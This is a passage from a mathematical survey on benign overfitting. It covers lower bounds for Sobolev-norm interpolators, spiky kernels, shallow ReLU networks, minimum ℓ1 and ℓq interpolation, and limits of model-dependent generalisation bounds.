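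The next step is to find many training points that are both noisy and well separated. With Gaussian noise, about 32 per cent of labels differ from the target by more than one standard deviation. For a small enough constant c, at least half of the points have no neighbour within c·n^(−1/d). Whether a point is isolated depends only on the inputs, not on the label noise, so a fixed fraction of the n points have both properties.

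Finally, we need to show that the interpolator stays wrong near most of these points. The case k = 1 is the simplest. By Morrey's inequality, if f changes by Δ within distance r of x_i, then the integral of ‖∇f‖^p over the ball of radius 2r around x_i is at least a constant times Δ^p·r^(d−p). Set r = a·n^(−1/d) for a small number a. Each such change then uses up at least

constant · Δ^p · a^(d−p) · n^(p/d−1)

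of the p-th power of the norm. The balls do not overlap, and the total available is at most a constant times γ^p·n^(p/d). So f can change by Δ this quickly at no more than a constant times γ^p·Δ^(−p)·a^(p−d)·n points. Since p > d, this number shrinks with a, and taking a proportional to γ^(−p/(p−d)) makes it less than half the number of noisy, separated points. Around the others, f remains within Δ of a wrong label throughout a ball of volume about a^d/n. There are order n of these balls, so they cover a share of order a^d of the space, which is the power of γ in the theorem.

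The same count works for larger k with kp in place of p, but the inequality that Karhadkar and colleagues state for this step fails when k ≥ 2. A linear function with slope 1 changes by r over a distance r, so the p-th power of the change is r^p, but their bound allows only about r^(kp), which is far less when r is small. The conclusion still holds for squared error, because a function with small k-th derivatives on a ball is close to a polynomial there, and a polynomial that moves quickly away from the wrong label soon overshoots the right value. Buchholz proves a correct version for p = 2. He shows that if u(x_0) = 1 at some point x_0, the mean square of u and its Sobolev norm cannot both be small, and he applies this to f̂ − f* near each training point, where f* is the true function.

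The bound weakens quickly as γ grows. For d = 3 and k = p = 2, the exponent pd/(kp−d) is 6, so the bound is 64 times smaller for an interpolator with twice the minimum norm.

Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, had already covered fits whose norm is within a constant factor of the minimum, for p = 2 and Buchholz's range of s. The training error only has to be below the noise variance by a fixed fraction, so their result also covers inexact fits such as gradient descent stopped late and ridge regression with a very small penalty.

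### What the smoothness range leaves out

Since k counts derivatives, it must be a whole number. For p = 2 the range is d/2 < k < 3d/4, which contains no whole number when d is 1, 2 or 4. For d = 3 it contains only k = 2, the order of the Laplace kernel. The range excludes very smooth functions in every dimension.

Some of this gap comes from the concentration inequality. Typical distances still dominate the sum of δ_i^(d−kp) up to k = 2d/p, and for p = 2 Buchholz likewise expects his range could probably extend to s < d. Beyond that point, the closest pair of training points, about n^(−2/d) apart, determines the norm. The upper bound on the norm then far exceeds n^(kp/d) and no longer prevents f from returning quickly to the true function near every training point.

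The proof does not extend to smoother kernels, but Buchholz conjectures that they also fail, and the risk formula predicts a larger error for them. Haas and colleagues prove part of this conjecture for p = 2, with inputs on a d-dimensional sphere and a kernel of any order s > d/2 that depends only on the inner product of two inputs. In this setting, the expected excess risk is at least cσ² for every n, where c > 0 does not depend on σ² or n. The theorem covers the neural tangent kernels of ReLU networks.

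This proof returns to the matrix C. Without any assumption of independence,

tr(C) ≥ ∑_i λ_i(XΣXᵀ)/λ_i(XXᵀ)²,

where λ_i(·) is the i-th largest eigenvalue of a matrix. For large n, λ_i(XXᵀ) is close to nλ_i and λ_i(XΣXᵀ) is close to nλ_i², so each term should be about 1/n and the n terms should add up to about 1. These approximations are poor for the smallest eigenvalues, and Haas and colleagues needed special properties of the sphere to control them. The result concerns only the average over training sets, so it does not exclude a small error on most of them.

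| Result | Inputs | Smoothness | Holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhlin and Zhai | random, d odd | Laplace kernel | with high probability |
| Buchholz | random, any d | p = 2, d/2 < s < 3d/4 | with high probability |
| Beaglehole and colleagues | regular grid | Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy kernels | on the grid |
| Haas and colleagues | random, any d | p = 2, d/2 < s < 3d/4, inexact fits | with high probability |
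| Haas and colleagues | random, on a sphere | p = 2, any s > d/2 | on average |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | random, any d | any p ≥ 1, d/p < k < 1.5d/p | with high probability |

None of these results shows how the constant depends on d. Mallinar and colleagues predicted an excess risk of about σ²/d for the Laplace kernel, so the constant may be very small in high dimension.

### Kernels with a narrow spike

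Haas and colleagues also constructed kernels that interpolate noisy labels in a fixed dimension and still generalise. They add a narrow spike to an ordinary smooth kernel K̃,

K(x, x′) = K̃(x, x′) + τ·K_w(x, x′),

where K_w is, for example, a Laplace kernel of very small bandwidth w, with K_w(x, x) = 1. If w is much smaller than the distance between any two training points, the spike part of the kernel matrix is almost exactly τI. The coefficients a are then (K̃ + τI)⁻¹y, with K̃ also denoting the kernel matrix of the smooth part, and these are the coefficients of ridge regression with penalty τ. At a new input away from the training points the spike contributes almost nothing, so the prediction is that of ridge regression. At a training point the spike supplies the residual, and the fit is exact.

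The interpolator is consistent, meaning its excess risk tends to zero, if τ is suitable for ridge regression and w shrinks slightly faster than n^(−2/d), the scale of the distance between the two closest inputs. If the target is smooth enough and the penalty is well chosen, the error falls at the best possible rate, up to a factor of log²n.

The spike adds about w^(−d) tiny eigenvalues of similar size, many more than n². This is the same remedy as adding a small constant to fast-decaying eigenvalues in a large finite dimension. The covariance changes with n here too, because w has to shrink as n grows.

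The construction does not contradict the lower bounds, which apply to interpolators whose norm, in one fixed Sobolev space, is within a constant factor of the minimum. Spikes are large in any fixed norm of this kind. For d = 3 and k = p = 2, spikes of width n^(−2/3) around all n points have a norm about n^(1/6) times the minimum. Substituting γ = n^(1/6) into the bound of Karhadkar and colleagues gives a constant times 1/n, which is also about the share of the space that the spikes occupy. The bound therefore allows the error to vanish when the norm is as large as that of the spikes.

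At each n, the spiky kernel can have the same set of finite-norm functions as an ordinary Laplace kernel. The two then differ only in how their norms weight smooth and rough functions. Therefore, if the kernel may change with n, its order s is not enough to predict whether interpolation fails.

Spikes in the interpolator are harmless under mean squared error because it averages over the inputs. But *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) proves that, for bounded kernels, the minimum-norm interpolator never converges to the true function in certain norms slightly stronger than root-mean-square error.

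Haas and colleagues transferred the idea to neural networks by adding a small, high-frequency wave to the ReLU activation function max(0, z). They trained two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points on a circle. The ordinary ReLU network fitted every label but generalised poorly. Adding a wave of amplitude 0.014 and frequency 100 brought the test error close to the optimum, and the network still fitted every label. They leave open how to do this for more complex architectures and data.

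### Networks with a single input

Minimum-norm neural networks are not kernel methods, because training changes their features. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, analysed the simplest case: one input, one hidden layer of unlimited width, and the smallest sum of squared weights that fits every label. (They leave an added linear term out of the sum.) Among all functions that fit the data, this selects the one that minimises

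∫ √(1 + x²)·|f″(x)| dx.

Apart from the weight √(1 + x²), this corresponds to a Sobolev norm with d = 1, k = 2 and p = 1. The theorem of Karhadkar and colleagues does not apply because it requires k < 1.5 here.

The inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the labels are a function with bounded slope plus independent noise of variance σ². For comparison, consider the curve that joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. At a fraction t of the way between two points, its value is the average of their labels with weights 1−t and t, so it stays between them. For large n its excess risk is about 2σ²/3, which is σ² times the average of (1−t)² + t² over t from 0 to 1, so overfitting is tempered.

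The minimum-norm network has fewer kinks than the curve that joins successive training points with straight lines. Where that curve would bend in the same direction at two successive points, the network can instead extend the straight lines on either side past the points until they meet, creating a peak outside the range of the two labels. When two training points are very close together and have different labels, the line through them is steep, and a tall peak can form beside them.

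How badly the interpolant overfits depends on how error is measured. Joshi and colleagues measure it by the mean of |f(x) − y|^q on new data. For 1 ≤ q < 2, which includes absolute error, the interpolant's error is, with high probability, within a constant factor of the true function's error. The factor grows like 1/(2 − q) as q approaches 2. For q ≥ 2, which includes squared error, the interpolant's error tends to infinity, so overfitting is catastrophic.

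The threshold at q = 2 follows from a rough estimate. A peak of height H needs a steep line on each side, so the gaps at both ends of an interval must be below about 1/(Hn). Each gap is this small with probability about 1/H, so a peak exceeds height H with probability about 1/H². The mean of H^q over such peaks is therefore finite only for q < 2. At q = 2, the tallest of n peaks has height about √n and the mean square grows only like ln n, so the divergence would be easy to miss in experiments of moderate size.

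Even for absolute error, the average over all training sets is infinite, because the network extends the last line beyond the outermost points to the edge of the interval, and that line can be steep if the two points that define it are close together. Mallinar and colleagues define their three regimes by this average, so they would classify the network as catastrophic for absolute error too, although it is tempered on nearly every training set.

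If the inputs lie on a regular grid, no two are close, and overfitting is tempered for every fixed q. The divergence therefore requires both label noise and random input positions, so results proved only on a grid, such as those of Beaglehole and colleagues, may not carry over to random inputs. The task also matters. Joshi and colleagues point to concurrent work by Kornowski and colleagues, who found tempered overfitting for such networks in classification, where only the sign of the output counts, so the height of a peak has no effect.

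## Interpolators that minimise other norms

Minimising the Euclidean norm is only one way to choose among the exact fits, and it causes some of the failures described so far. With equal variances and many more features than samples (p much larger than n), the minimum-norm interpolator keeps only a fraction n/p of the signal. Other training algorithms lead to other norms. Adamczak and colleagues point out that mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent, can reach the exact fit with the smallest ℓq norm, (∑|θ_i|^q)^(1/q), for any q > 1. (In this section q is the exponent of the norm.) Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, favours solutions with the smallest ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute weight) in various settings.

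### The best exact fit

No choice of norm can beat the ideal interpolator of Muthukumar and colleagues, which they derive with a change of variables. Let W = XΣ^(−1/2) be the whitened inputs, as in Holzmüller's proof, and let u = Σ^(1/2)(θ − θ*). The excess risk of θ is then ‖u‖², and θ fits every label exactly when Wu = ε. The shortest such u is Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹ε, so the ideal interpolator is

θ* + Σ^(−1/2)Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹ε,

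and its excess risk is εᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹ε. It has no signal error, and it fits the noise in the least harmful way.

For Gaussian inputs, the entries of W are independent standard Gaussian variables whatever Σ is, so this floor depends only on n, p and the noise. The lower bound given earlier, σ²n/(√p + 2√n)², has a counterpart from above. With high probability the floor is at most about σ²n/(√p − 2√n)². At n = 100 and p = 10,000, the two bounds are 0.007σ² and 0.016σ². (The corollaries as printed add a further σ² to both bounds. The proof does not produce this term, which would make benign overfitting impossible.)

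The lower bound is still of order σ²n/p for dependent features if the whitened feature vectors are sub-Gaussian. If the whitened vectors are only bounded in length by √p, as Fourier features are, the bound is weaker by a factor of ln n. Muthukumar and colleagues prove the matching upper bound only for Gaussian inputs and for independent sub-Gaussian components, so with dependent features even the ideal interpolator may do worse than σ²n/p.

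With equal variances, the minimum-Euclidean-norm interpolator already fits the noise this well and fails only because it loses the signal. When θ* is sparse (few of its coefficients are non-zero), Muthukumar and colleagues avoid this loss with a hybrid method that first recovers the signal and then fits the remaining noise harmlessly. They show that its excess risk has the lowest order that any interpolator can achieve. However, the hybrid does not minimise any norm, whereas a minimum-norm interpolator has to handle both the signal and the noise with a single norm.

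### The ℓ1 norm

Basis pursuit, which minimises the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights), recovers a sparse signal exactly from noiseless labels. Unlike the Euclidean norm, the ℓ1 norm depends on the coordinate axes, so sparsity refers to the original features.

Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum ℓ1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, determined its excess risk for Gaussian inputs with Σ = I and Gaussian noise. With high probability,

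|R(θ̂) − σ²/ln(p/n)| ≤ c·σ²/ln(p/n)^(3/2).

The theorem requires that θ* have at most a constant times n/ln(p/n)⁵ non-zero coefficients, and that p lie between a constant times n·ln²n and e^(c′n^(1/5)), for a constant c′. The excess risk therefore tends to zero if p grows like n^a for some a > 1. This result disproved a conjecture of Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer, who had shown that the error can stay at order σ² if an adversary chooses the noise.

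The convergence is very slow, since halving the error requires squaring the ratio p/n. At n = 400 and p = 20,000 with σ² = 1, the formula gives an excess risk of 0.26, while the lower bound for all interpolators is 0.02. For a signal of length 1, the Euclidean interpolator does worse, with an excess risk of about 1.0 (0.98 from the signal and 0.02 from the noise). Simulations by Wang and colleagues at this size match the ℓ1 formula.

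To see where the logarithm comes from, take θ* = 0, so that the fit w contains only noise. Wang and colleagues use a comparison theorem for Gaussian matrices, the Gaussian minimax theorem, to replace the n equations Xw = ε by a single condition. The simpler problem is to minimise ‖w‖_1 subject to

⟨w, h⟩² ≥ n(σ² + ‖w‖²),

where h is one vector of p independent standard Gaussian variables, ⟨w, h⟩ is the inner product and ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length. With the Euclidean norm in place of ‖w‖_1, the solution is proportional to h. It uses all p coordinates and has squared length σ²n/(p − n), in line with the earlier formulas.

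The ℓ1 solution uses only about the n coordinates where |h_i| is largest. Its weights are proportional to |h_i| − t, where t ≈ √(2 ln(p/n)) is the level that n of the p coordinates exceed. The excesses over t follow roughly an exponential distribution with mean 1/t and mean square 2/t². Inserting these into the condition gives

‖w‖² ≈ 2σ²/t² = σ²/ln(p/n).

A minimum-ℓ1 fit has at most n non-zero weights, however large p is. This sparsity makes the ℓ1 norm good at recovering sparse signals but bad at fitting noise, because the fit cannot spread the noise thinly over all the features.

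Any other sparse fit has the same difficulty. An exact fit with n non-zero weights uses n columns of X. For Gaussian inputs, even the most favourable choice among the p columns has a largest singular value of at most about √n·(2 + √(2 ln(ep/n))), by a union bound over all the choices. The weights that reproduce ε therefore have squared length at least about

σ²/(2 + √(2 ln(ep/n)))².

With a million times as many features as examples, this is 0.018σ², compared with 0.000001σ² for the ideal interpolator. Chatterji and Long's earlier lower bound for sparse interpolators also shrinks only logarithmically.

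### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

For 1 < q < 2, an ℓq norm still favours large weights on a few features, but the solution uses all p features. Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) found in *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias* that these interpolators can generalise better than those with q = 1 or q = 2. Their inputs are Gaussian with Σ = I, the noise variance is constant, and the signal has one nonzero coefficient, equal to 1.

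Let q′ be the dual exponent, defined by 1/q + 1/q′ = 1, so that q′ = 2 at q = 2 and q′ → ∞ as q → 1. Suppose the fit gives weight 1 − δ to the signal feature. The other features must then fit residuals of variance σ² + δ². By the Gaussian comparison, the cheapest way to do so has ℓq norm of about √(n(σ² + δ²))/p^(1/q′), up to a factor that depends on q. The interpolator therefore chooses δ to minimise

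(1 − δ)^q + (n/p^(2/q′))^(q/2) · (σ² + δ²)^(q/2).

If n is much larger than p^(2/q′), the second term dominates and δ stays small. Setting the derivative to zero gives a signal error of about

δ² ≈ σ^(4−2q) · p^(2q−2)/n^q.

At q = 2 the condition would require n to be much larger than p, which is impossible for an interpolator in this regime, so the minimum-Euclidean-norm interpolator fails to recover the signal. The condition becomes easier to meet as q falls towards 1.

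Falling q has the opposite effect on the noise. The weights that fit the noise are now proportional to |h_i|^(q′−1), which becomes more uneven as q′ grows. Their squared length is σ²n/p times

E|g|^(2q′−2)/(E|g|^(q′))²,

where g is a standard Gaussian variable. This factor is 1 at q = 2, 1.7 at q = 4/3, 4.2 at q = 1.2, about 70 at q = 1.1 and about 36,000 at q = 1.05.

Donhauser and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that have the same two terms and agree up to constants when q is fixed and n is large. For the noise part, their lower bound is the general one, σ²n/p. The table gives the resulting rates, up to logarithmic factors for the ℓq norms.

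| Norm | p = n^1.5 | p = n² | Noise error relative to σ²n/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2σ²/ln n | σ²/ln n | grows with p/n |
| q = 1.05 | n^(−0.5) | n^(−0.85) | 36,000 |
| q = 1.1 | n^(−0.5) | n^(−0.7) | 70 |
| q = 1.2 | n^(−0.5) | n^(−0.4) | 4.2 |
| ℓ2 | no decay | no decay | 1 |
| Floor for every exact fit | n^(−0.5) | n^(−1) | 1 |

Values of q close to 1 have the best exponents but can give large errors at realistic sample sizes, as the last column shows. With p = n² and q = 1.05, the noise error is about 36,000σ²/n, which is below the ℓ1 rate of σ²/ln n only when n exceeds roughly half a million. The theorem also requires q − 1 to exceed a constant multiple of 1/ln ln p, and ln ln p is only 2.6 at a million features.

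In simulations with n = 100, p = 5,000 and σ = 1, the best q was still strictly between 1 and 2, whereas q = 1 was best without noise. Donhauser and colleagues saw the same shift in classifiers trained on a leukaemia data set with 7,070 features and 72 patients when they flipped some of the training labels. For classification with Gaussian inputs, they prove that the rate can reach 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, for a wider range of norms than in regression. Shrinkage of the signal does less harm in classification because only the direction of the weight vector matters. Every interpolating classifier still has an error in direction of at least order n/p.

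They do not recommend any of these interpolators for noisy data in practice, where explicit regularisation is the better choice.

### An ℓ1 failure that the covariance does not reveal

All these rates assume Gaussian inputs. Wang and colleagues expected theirs to hold more generally, because simulations with log-normal and random-sign inputs followed the same curve. Barzilai and Shamir have since constructed data with independent sub-Gaussian components on which the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator fails badly, although it would generalise well on Gaussian data with the same covariance.

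In one example, the first feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the remaining features is +s or −s for some s < 1, and all the signs are independent. There is no signal, so θ* = 0. There are more than 2n·2ⁿ features, so with probability at least 1 − e^(−n), all 2ⁿ possible sign patterns across the n training examples occur among the remaining features.

Consider the cost, in ℓ1 norm, of fitting a vector z with the small features alone. One unit of weight on a small feature changes every prediction by exactly s, so the cost is at least max_j|z_j|/s. That much is also enough, because any vector whose entries lie between −M and M is M times a weighted average of sign patterns. The cost therefore depends only on the largest entry of z. The weight w_1 on the first feature, whose value in example j is x_j1, must minimise

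|w_1| + max_j |ε_j − x_j1·w_1|/s.

Since s < 1, reducing the largest residual always matters more than keeping w_1 small. The minimum is at the midpoint between the largest and smallest of the n numbers x_j1·ε_j.

A midpoint is very sensitive to outliers. Barzilai and Shamir choose noise that nearly always has the same size, slightly below σ, with a random sign. With probability 1/n, independently for each label, it is 1 + √(ln n) times larger. This noise is still sub-Gaussian, with a constant that does not depend on n. Exactly one label has large noise with probability at least 1/e, and that label pulls the midpoint to at least σ√(ln n)/3 in absolute value. Hence, with probability at least 1/5, every minimum-ℓ1 interpolator satisfies

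R(θ̂) ≥ σ²·ln(n)/9.

If the small features were Gaussian, the norm needed to fit z with them would be nearly proportional to the Euclidean length of z. The weight w_1 would then minimise the average squared residual instead of the largest residual. A single outlier among n labels hardly affects that average, and existing theorems for Gaussian data give benign overfitting for this covariance and number of features.

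The example is extreme because the bound exceeds σ² only when n is above about 8,100, which requires more than 2^8100 features. It also depends on the noise distribution, since with Gaussian noise the midpoint has a variance of about 0.41σ²/ln n and the error in w_1 tends to zero. The theorem shows that assumptions about the covariance and sub-Gaussian tails alone cannot give a general guarantee for the ℓ1 norm, but it does not show that the method fails on sub-Gaussian data of ordinary size. Wang and colleagues' simulations used far fewer features, equal variances and Gaussian noise, so their results do not conflict with the theorem.

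Barzilai and Shamir also give a small numerical example with strongly dependent features, cos(jz)/j for j up to 2,000, where z is a single random number. With 75 noisy samples, the minimum-ℓ1 fit is visibly worse than the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ fits. This is only one illustration, but its features resemble those of kernel regression much more closely than independent signs do.

### Conditions for norms above ℓ1

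For every q > 1, including q = ∞, Barzilai and Shamir prove that benign overfitting still occurs when Gaussian components are replaced by independent sub-Gaussian ones. By duality, the smallest ℓ_q norm needed to fit z with the tail feature matrix X_t is the largest value of zᵀλ over vectors λ with ‖X_tᵀλ‖_q′ ≤ 1. If q′ is finite, this dual norm sums contributions from all the features. Each entry of X_tᵀλ is a weighted sum of n independent variables, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian as long as no single entry of λ dominates. They show that a nearly optimal λ with this property exists. At q = 1 the dual norm is a maximum, which depends on the most extreme feature, and the central limit theorem gives little information about extremes.

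Suppose that k features of comparable variance carry a signal of bounded size and that m further features have variance τ each, where τ may shrink as n grows. The sufficient condition, up to logarithmic factors, is that k be small compared with n and that

τ·m^(2/q′)·k^(max(2/q−1, 0)) ≪ n ≪ m^(min(2/q′, 1)).

The first inequality keeps the tail from absorbing the signal, and the second lets it absorb the noise. At q = 2 they become τm ≪ n ≪ m, which matches the condition of Bartlett and colleagues and is therefore also necessary. At q = ∞ they become τm² ≪ n ≪ m, so the tail's total variance τm must be far below n/m, whereas for the Euclidean norm it only has to be far below n. The bound on the excess risk shrinks slowly because one of its terms is at best of order n^(−1/4).

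For other norms the condition is only sufficient. When q ≥ 2, the second inequality cannot be relaxed by more than logarithmic factors, because every exact fit has an excess risk of at least order σ²n/p. When q < 2, the second inequality is not necessary. For example, with Gaussian inputs of equal variance, p = n² and q = 1.1, m^(2/q′) is about n^0.36, far below n, but the excess risk vanishes like n^(−0.7) by the theorem of Donhauser and colleagues. The minimisation over δ above suggests that the fit loses the signal when the first inequality fails, but Barzilai and Shamir do not prove a lower bound that shows this.

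Adamczak and colleagues allow the tail features to have unequal variances. For 1 < q ≤ 2 they need only slightly more than 2q′ moments of the inputs and four moments of the noise. The noise condition in their theorem is n/R* → 0, where

R* = (∑_{i>k} λ_i^(q′/2))² / ∑_{i>k} λ_i^(q′)

reduces to the effective rank R_k at q = 2. They also require n to be at most a constant times a second effective rank, which plays the part of r_k.

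For eigenvalues i^(−α) with α > 2/q′, this second rank grows too slowly for any split to meet the conditions. The threshold 2/q′ is 1 for the Euclidean norm, 2/3 for q = 1.5 and 1/3 for q = 1.2, so the conditions require slower decay as q approaches 1. At q = 2, the lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues shows that interpolation fails for every α > 1. For other q, Adamczak and colleagues prove only upper bounds on the excess risk, so a violated condition does not prove failure.

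The same caution applies when the variances are equal. Adamczak and colleagues write that benign overfitting cannot then occur for a signal of constant size, however sparse, once n is below the second effective rank. This is plausible, since for such n the tail fits signal and noise alike with very little increase in norm, but they infer it from conditions that are only sufficient. The theorem of Donhauser and colleagues applies to larger n, where a sparse signal is preserved.

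Kur and Bizeul (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, extend that sparse case to other inputs. They assume independent sub-Gaussian components with equal variances (random signs, for instance), Gaussian noise and a signal with a bounded number of non-zero coefficients. Their theorem covers every q between 1 + C/ln p and 2, for a constant C. The main tool is 2-uniform convexity. A norm is 2-uniformly convex if the midpoint of any two vectors of norm 1 has norm at most 1 minus a positive constant times the squared distance between them. For the ℓq norm that constant is proportional to q − 1, so the ℓ1 norm does not have this property.

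Kur and Bizeul describe their bounds as sharp. Adamczak and colleagues credit them with the upper bound in the rate of Donhauser and colleagues, up to extra logarithmic factors. The noise term in the lower bound follows from the floor σ²n/p, which already holds for sub-Gaussian inputs. At the lower end of the range of q, where q = 1 + C/ln p, the ℓq norm of any vector is within a constant factor of its ℓ1 norm. Random-sign inputs alone therefore do not make nearly ℓ1 interpolation fail when p grows like a moderate power of n. The failure that Barzilai and Shamir construct relies on exponentially many features and on noise with growing outliers.

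## Whether the data can reveal that interpolation has failed

An interpolator has zero training error whether or not it predicts well, and the conditions for failure involve the spectrum and the noise variance, which an analyst rarely knows. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, proved that any bound on the minimum-norm interpolator's excess risk calculated only from the fitted model and the sample size n is in some cases large even though the excess risk is small, under a mild condition on how the bound changes with n.

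### The theorem of Bartlett and Long

Some bounds on excess risk are functions ε(h, n, δ) of only the fitted model h, the sample size n and a failure probability δ. Such a bound is valid if, for every n and every distribution in a broad class, the excess risk of h is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The class contains all distributions for which the inputs and the label are jointly sub-Gaussian with parameter 1, including discrete ones. Any bound computed from the norm of the weights and the sample size has this form, however it was proved.

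The condition on n is that the bound must be *bounded antimonotonic*. This means that there is a constant c ≥ 1 such that

ε(h, n_2, δ) ≤ c·ε(h, n_1, δ) whenever n_2/2 ≤ n_1 ≤ n_2,

for every h and δ. In other words, if the model stays the same and the sample size at most doubles, the bound grows by at most a factor of c. A bound that never increases with n satisfies this with c = 1. The condition is much weaker than monotonicity, since even a bound that grows like n³ satisfies it with c = 8. It excludes bounds that grow exponentially or jump erratically between nearby sample sizes.

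For every valid bound of this kind, there are distributions with Gaussian inputs, one for each sample size n, on which the minimum-norm interpolator has excess risk at most of order 1/√n with high probability. But for most n, the bound exceeds a fixed positive constant with probability at least 1/2. Between any two successive large square numbers, the share of sample sizes that are exceptions is at most of order 1/log(1/δ).

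### Two distributions that lead to the same fits

The proof starts from a benign distribution with Gaussian inputs in about n² dimensions and noise variance σ² = 1/81. The input covariance has one eigenvalue of 1/81, and all the others are equal and tiny. The split index k* is 1 and R_1 is about n², so both noise terms, k*/n and n/R_{k*}, are about 1/n. The theorem's rate of 1/√n comes from the cruder bound on the signal error.

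Bartlett and Long draw 2n inputs from this distribution, keep them fixed, and define a new distribution that picks one of them at random and gives it a fresh noisy label. The variances are small enough that this 2n-point distribution nearly always belongs to the class on which the bound must be valid.

Suppose we train on 2n·ln 2 (about 1.39n) examples from the 2n-point distribution. Each input then appears 0.69 times on average. About half never appear, and about 35 per cent appear exactly once. At an input that appears once, the interpolator repeats the training label, including its noise. A new example with the same input has independent noise, so the mean squared error there is 2σ², twice that of the best rule. The excess risk is therefore at least about 0.35σ². Including inputs that appear several times raises this lower bound to about 0.42σ².

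As in Holzmüller's example with repeated inputs, no exact fit exists, and the minimum-norm solution fits the average label at each distinct input. We can therefore merge the copies of each input into one example with the average label without changing the fitted model.

The merged sample looks like an ordinary sample with Gaussian inputs. With a fixed number of draws this would be only approximately true, because the counts for the 2n inputs must add up to the total and so depend slightly on one another. Bartlett and Long therefore let the number of draws follow a Poisson distribution with mean 2n·ln 2. This makes the counts independent, and each input appears at least once with probability exactly 1/2. Since the 2n inputs were independent Gaussian draws and each is kept or dropped independently, those that remain are also independent Gaussian draws, about n of them.

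Thus, averaged over the choice of the 2n inputs, the merged sample has exactly the same distribution as a sample of about n examples with Gaussian inputs and labels that are each the average of a random number of noisy labels. That Gaussian distribution is benign, because averaging only reduces the noise.

| | 2n-point distribution | Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the training set | about 1.39n | about n |
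| Distinct inputs | about n | about n |
| Training error | about 0.28σ² | 0 |
| Excess risk | about 0.42σ² | at most of order 1/√n |

The bound may use only the fitted model h, δ and the sample size. The model has the same distribution in both cases and the analyst chooses δ, so only the sample size differs. At 1.39n examples, a valid bound must usually be at least 0.42σ², because the 2n-point distribution could have produced h. Applying the condition on n with n_1 = n and n_2 = 1.39n shows that the bound at n examples is at least 0.42σ²/c, although the excess risk for Gaussian inputs is close to zero.

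The size of the merged sample is random, so the argument so far concerns an average over sample sizes. The size is spread over roughly √n values around n, each with probability of order 1/√n. If the bound were small for a large share of these values, the average would change noticeably. A few such values would have little effect on it, so the theorem allows a few exceptional sample sizes.

The proof relies on two restrictions. The bound must hold even for distributions concentrated on finitely many points, so the conclusion may not apply to a bound that is valid only for Gaussian inputs. The bound also cannot use the training set itself, where the repeated inputs would be obvious.

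### Failures of uniform convergence

Uniform convergence is the standard way to derive bounds that depend on the model. We choose a set of models that very probably contains the fitted one and bound the gap between training error and test error for all of them at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that this approach can fail even with the smallest possible set of models. They fix a collection of typical training sets, with total probability at least 1 − δ, and consider only the models that the algorithm produces on them. The bound is then the largest absolute gap over all pairings of these models with these training sets.

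Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example has a few signal coordinates that determine the class and a very large number of Gaussian noise coordinates. One step of gradient descent produces a classifier with almost no test error, but that classifier gets every example wrong when the signs of the noise coordinates in its training set are flipped. The flipped set is exactly as probable as the original, so any high-probability collection of training sets contains such pairs. A classifier trained on one set in a pair has test error near 0 but error 1 on the other set, so the uniform convergence bound is close to 1 and useless.

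They found the same effect in a two-layer network trained to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the new points. On MNIST, test error fell like n^(−0.43), while two published norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68.

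Bartlett and Long point out a limit of this argument. It relies on a good model that does badly on one particular sample, so the failure concerns guarantees that a model is bad. To guarantee that a model is good, we need only rule out bad models that do well on the training data. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result does not cover such one-sided bounds, but they note that existing techniques essentially control the two-sided gap.

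Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, studied this question for the minimum-norm interpolator. They used Gaussian inputs with a fixed number of signal features and many "junk" features whose variances add up to S. For each n, as the number of junk features goes to infinity, the interpolator becomes ridge regression on the signal features with penalty S. Its excess risk tends to zero if S/n does.

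A uniform bound over all models with norm no larger than the interpolator's fails completely here. The sample covariance differs from Σ by about √(S/n) in the worst direction, and the interpolator's squared norm is about σ²n/S. Some models within that norm therefore have a gap between training and population error of order σ²√(n/S), which tends to infinity.

Considering only the models that the algorithm typically produces does not help either. For simplicity, suppose there are only junk features, so the labels are pure noise. If we flip the sign of every input and fit the interpolator to the flipped inputs with the same labels, it predicts −y_j at an original input x_j. The error there is 2y_j, so the mean squared error on the original sample is 4σ². The test error is about σ², so the gap is about 3σ², but the two-sided bound would have to tend to σ² to prove that the excess risk vanishes.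 The same argument applies to the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator and many others.

### Bounds restricted to exact fits

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro obtained a useful bound by considering only models that fit every training label. Among exact fits of length at most α times the minimum, for α ≥ 1, the worst test error tends to α²σ². An exact fit 10 per cent longer than the minimum therefore has excess risk of at most about 0.21σ².

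Let g be the largest variance of the inputs along any direction perpendicular to all the training inputs. We can add a vector in that direction to the interpolator θ̂ without changing the fit. If this increases the squared length by (α² − 1)‖θ̂‖², it adds about g(α² − 1)‖θ̂‖² to the test error. In this setting g is about S/n and ‖θ̂‖² is about σ²n/S, so the added error is about (α² − 1)σ². The interpolator's own test error is σ², so the total is about α²σ².

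They conjectured that a similar bound holds much more widely, with test error at most about B²·E‖x‖²/n for every exact fit of length at most B. Earlier theory implied a bound of this form, but with a factor of 200,000·log³n, which is far too large to show that the excess risk vanishes. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues then proved the conjecture for Gaussian data in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every exact fit of length at most B satisfies

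test error ≤ (1 + γ)·B²·tr(Σ)/n,

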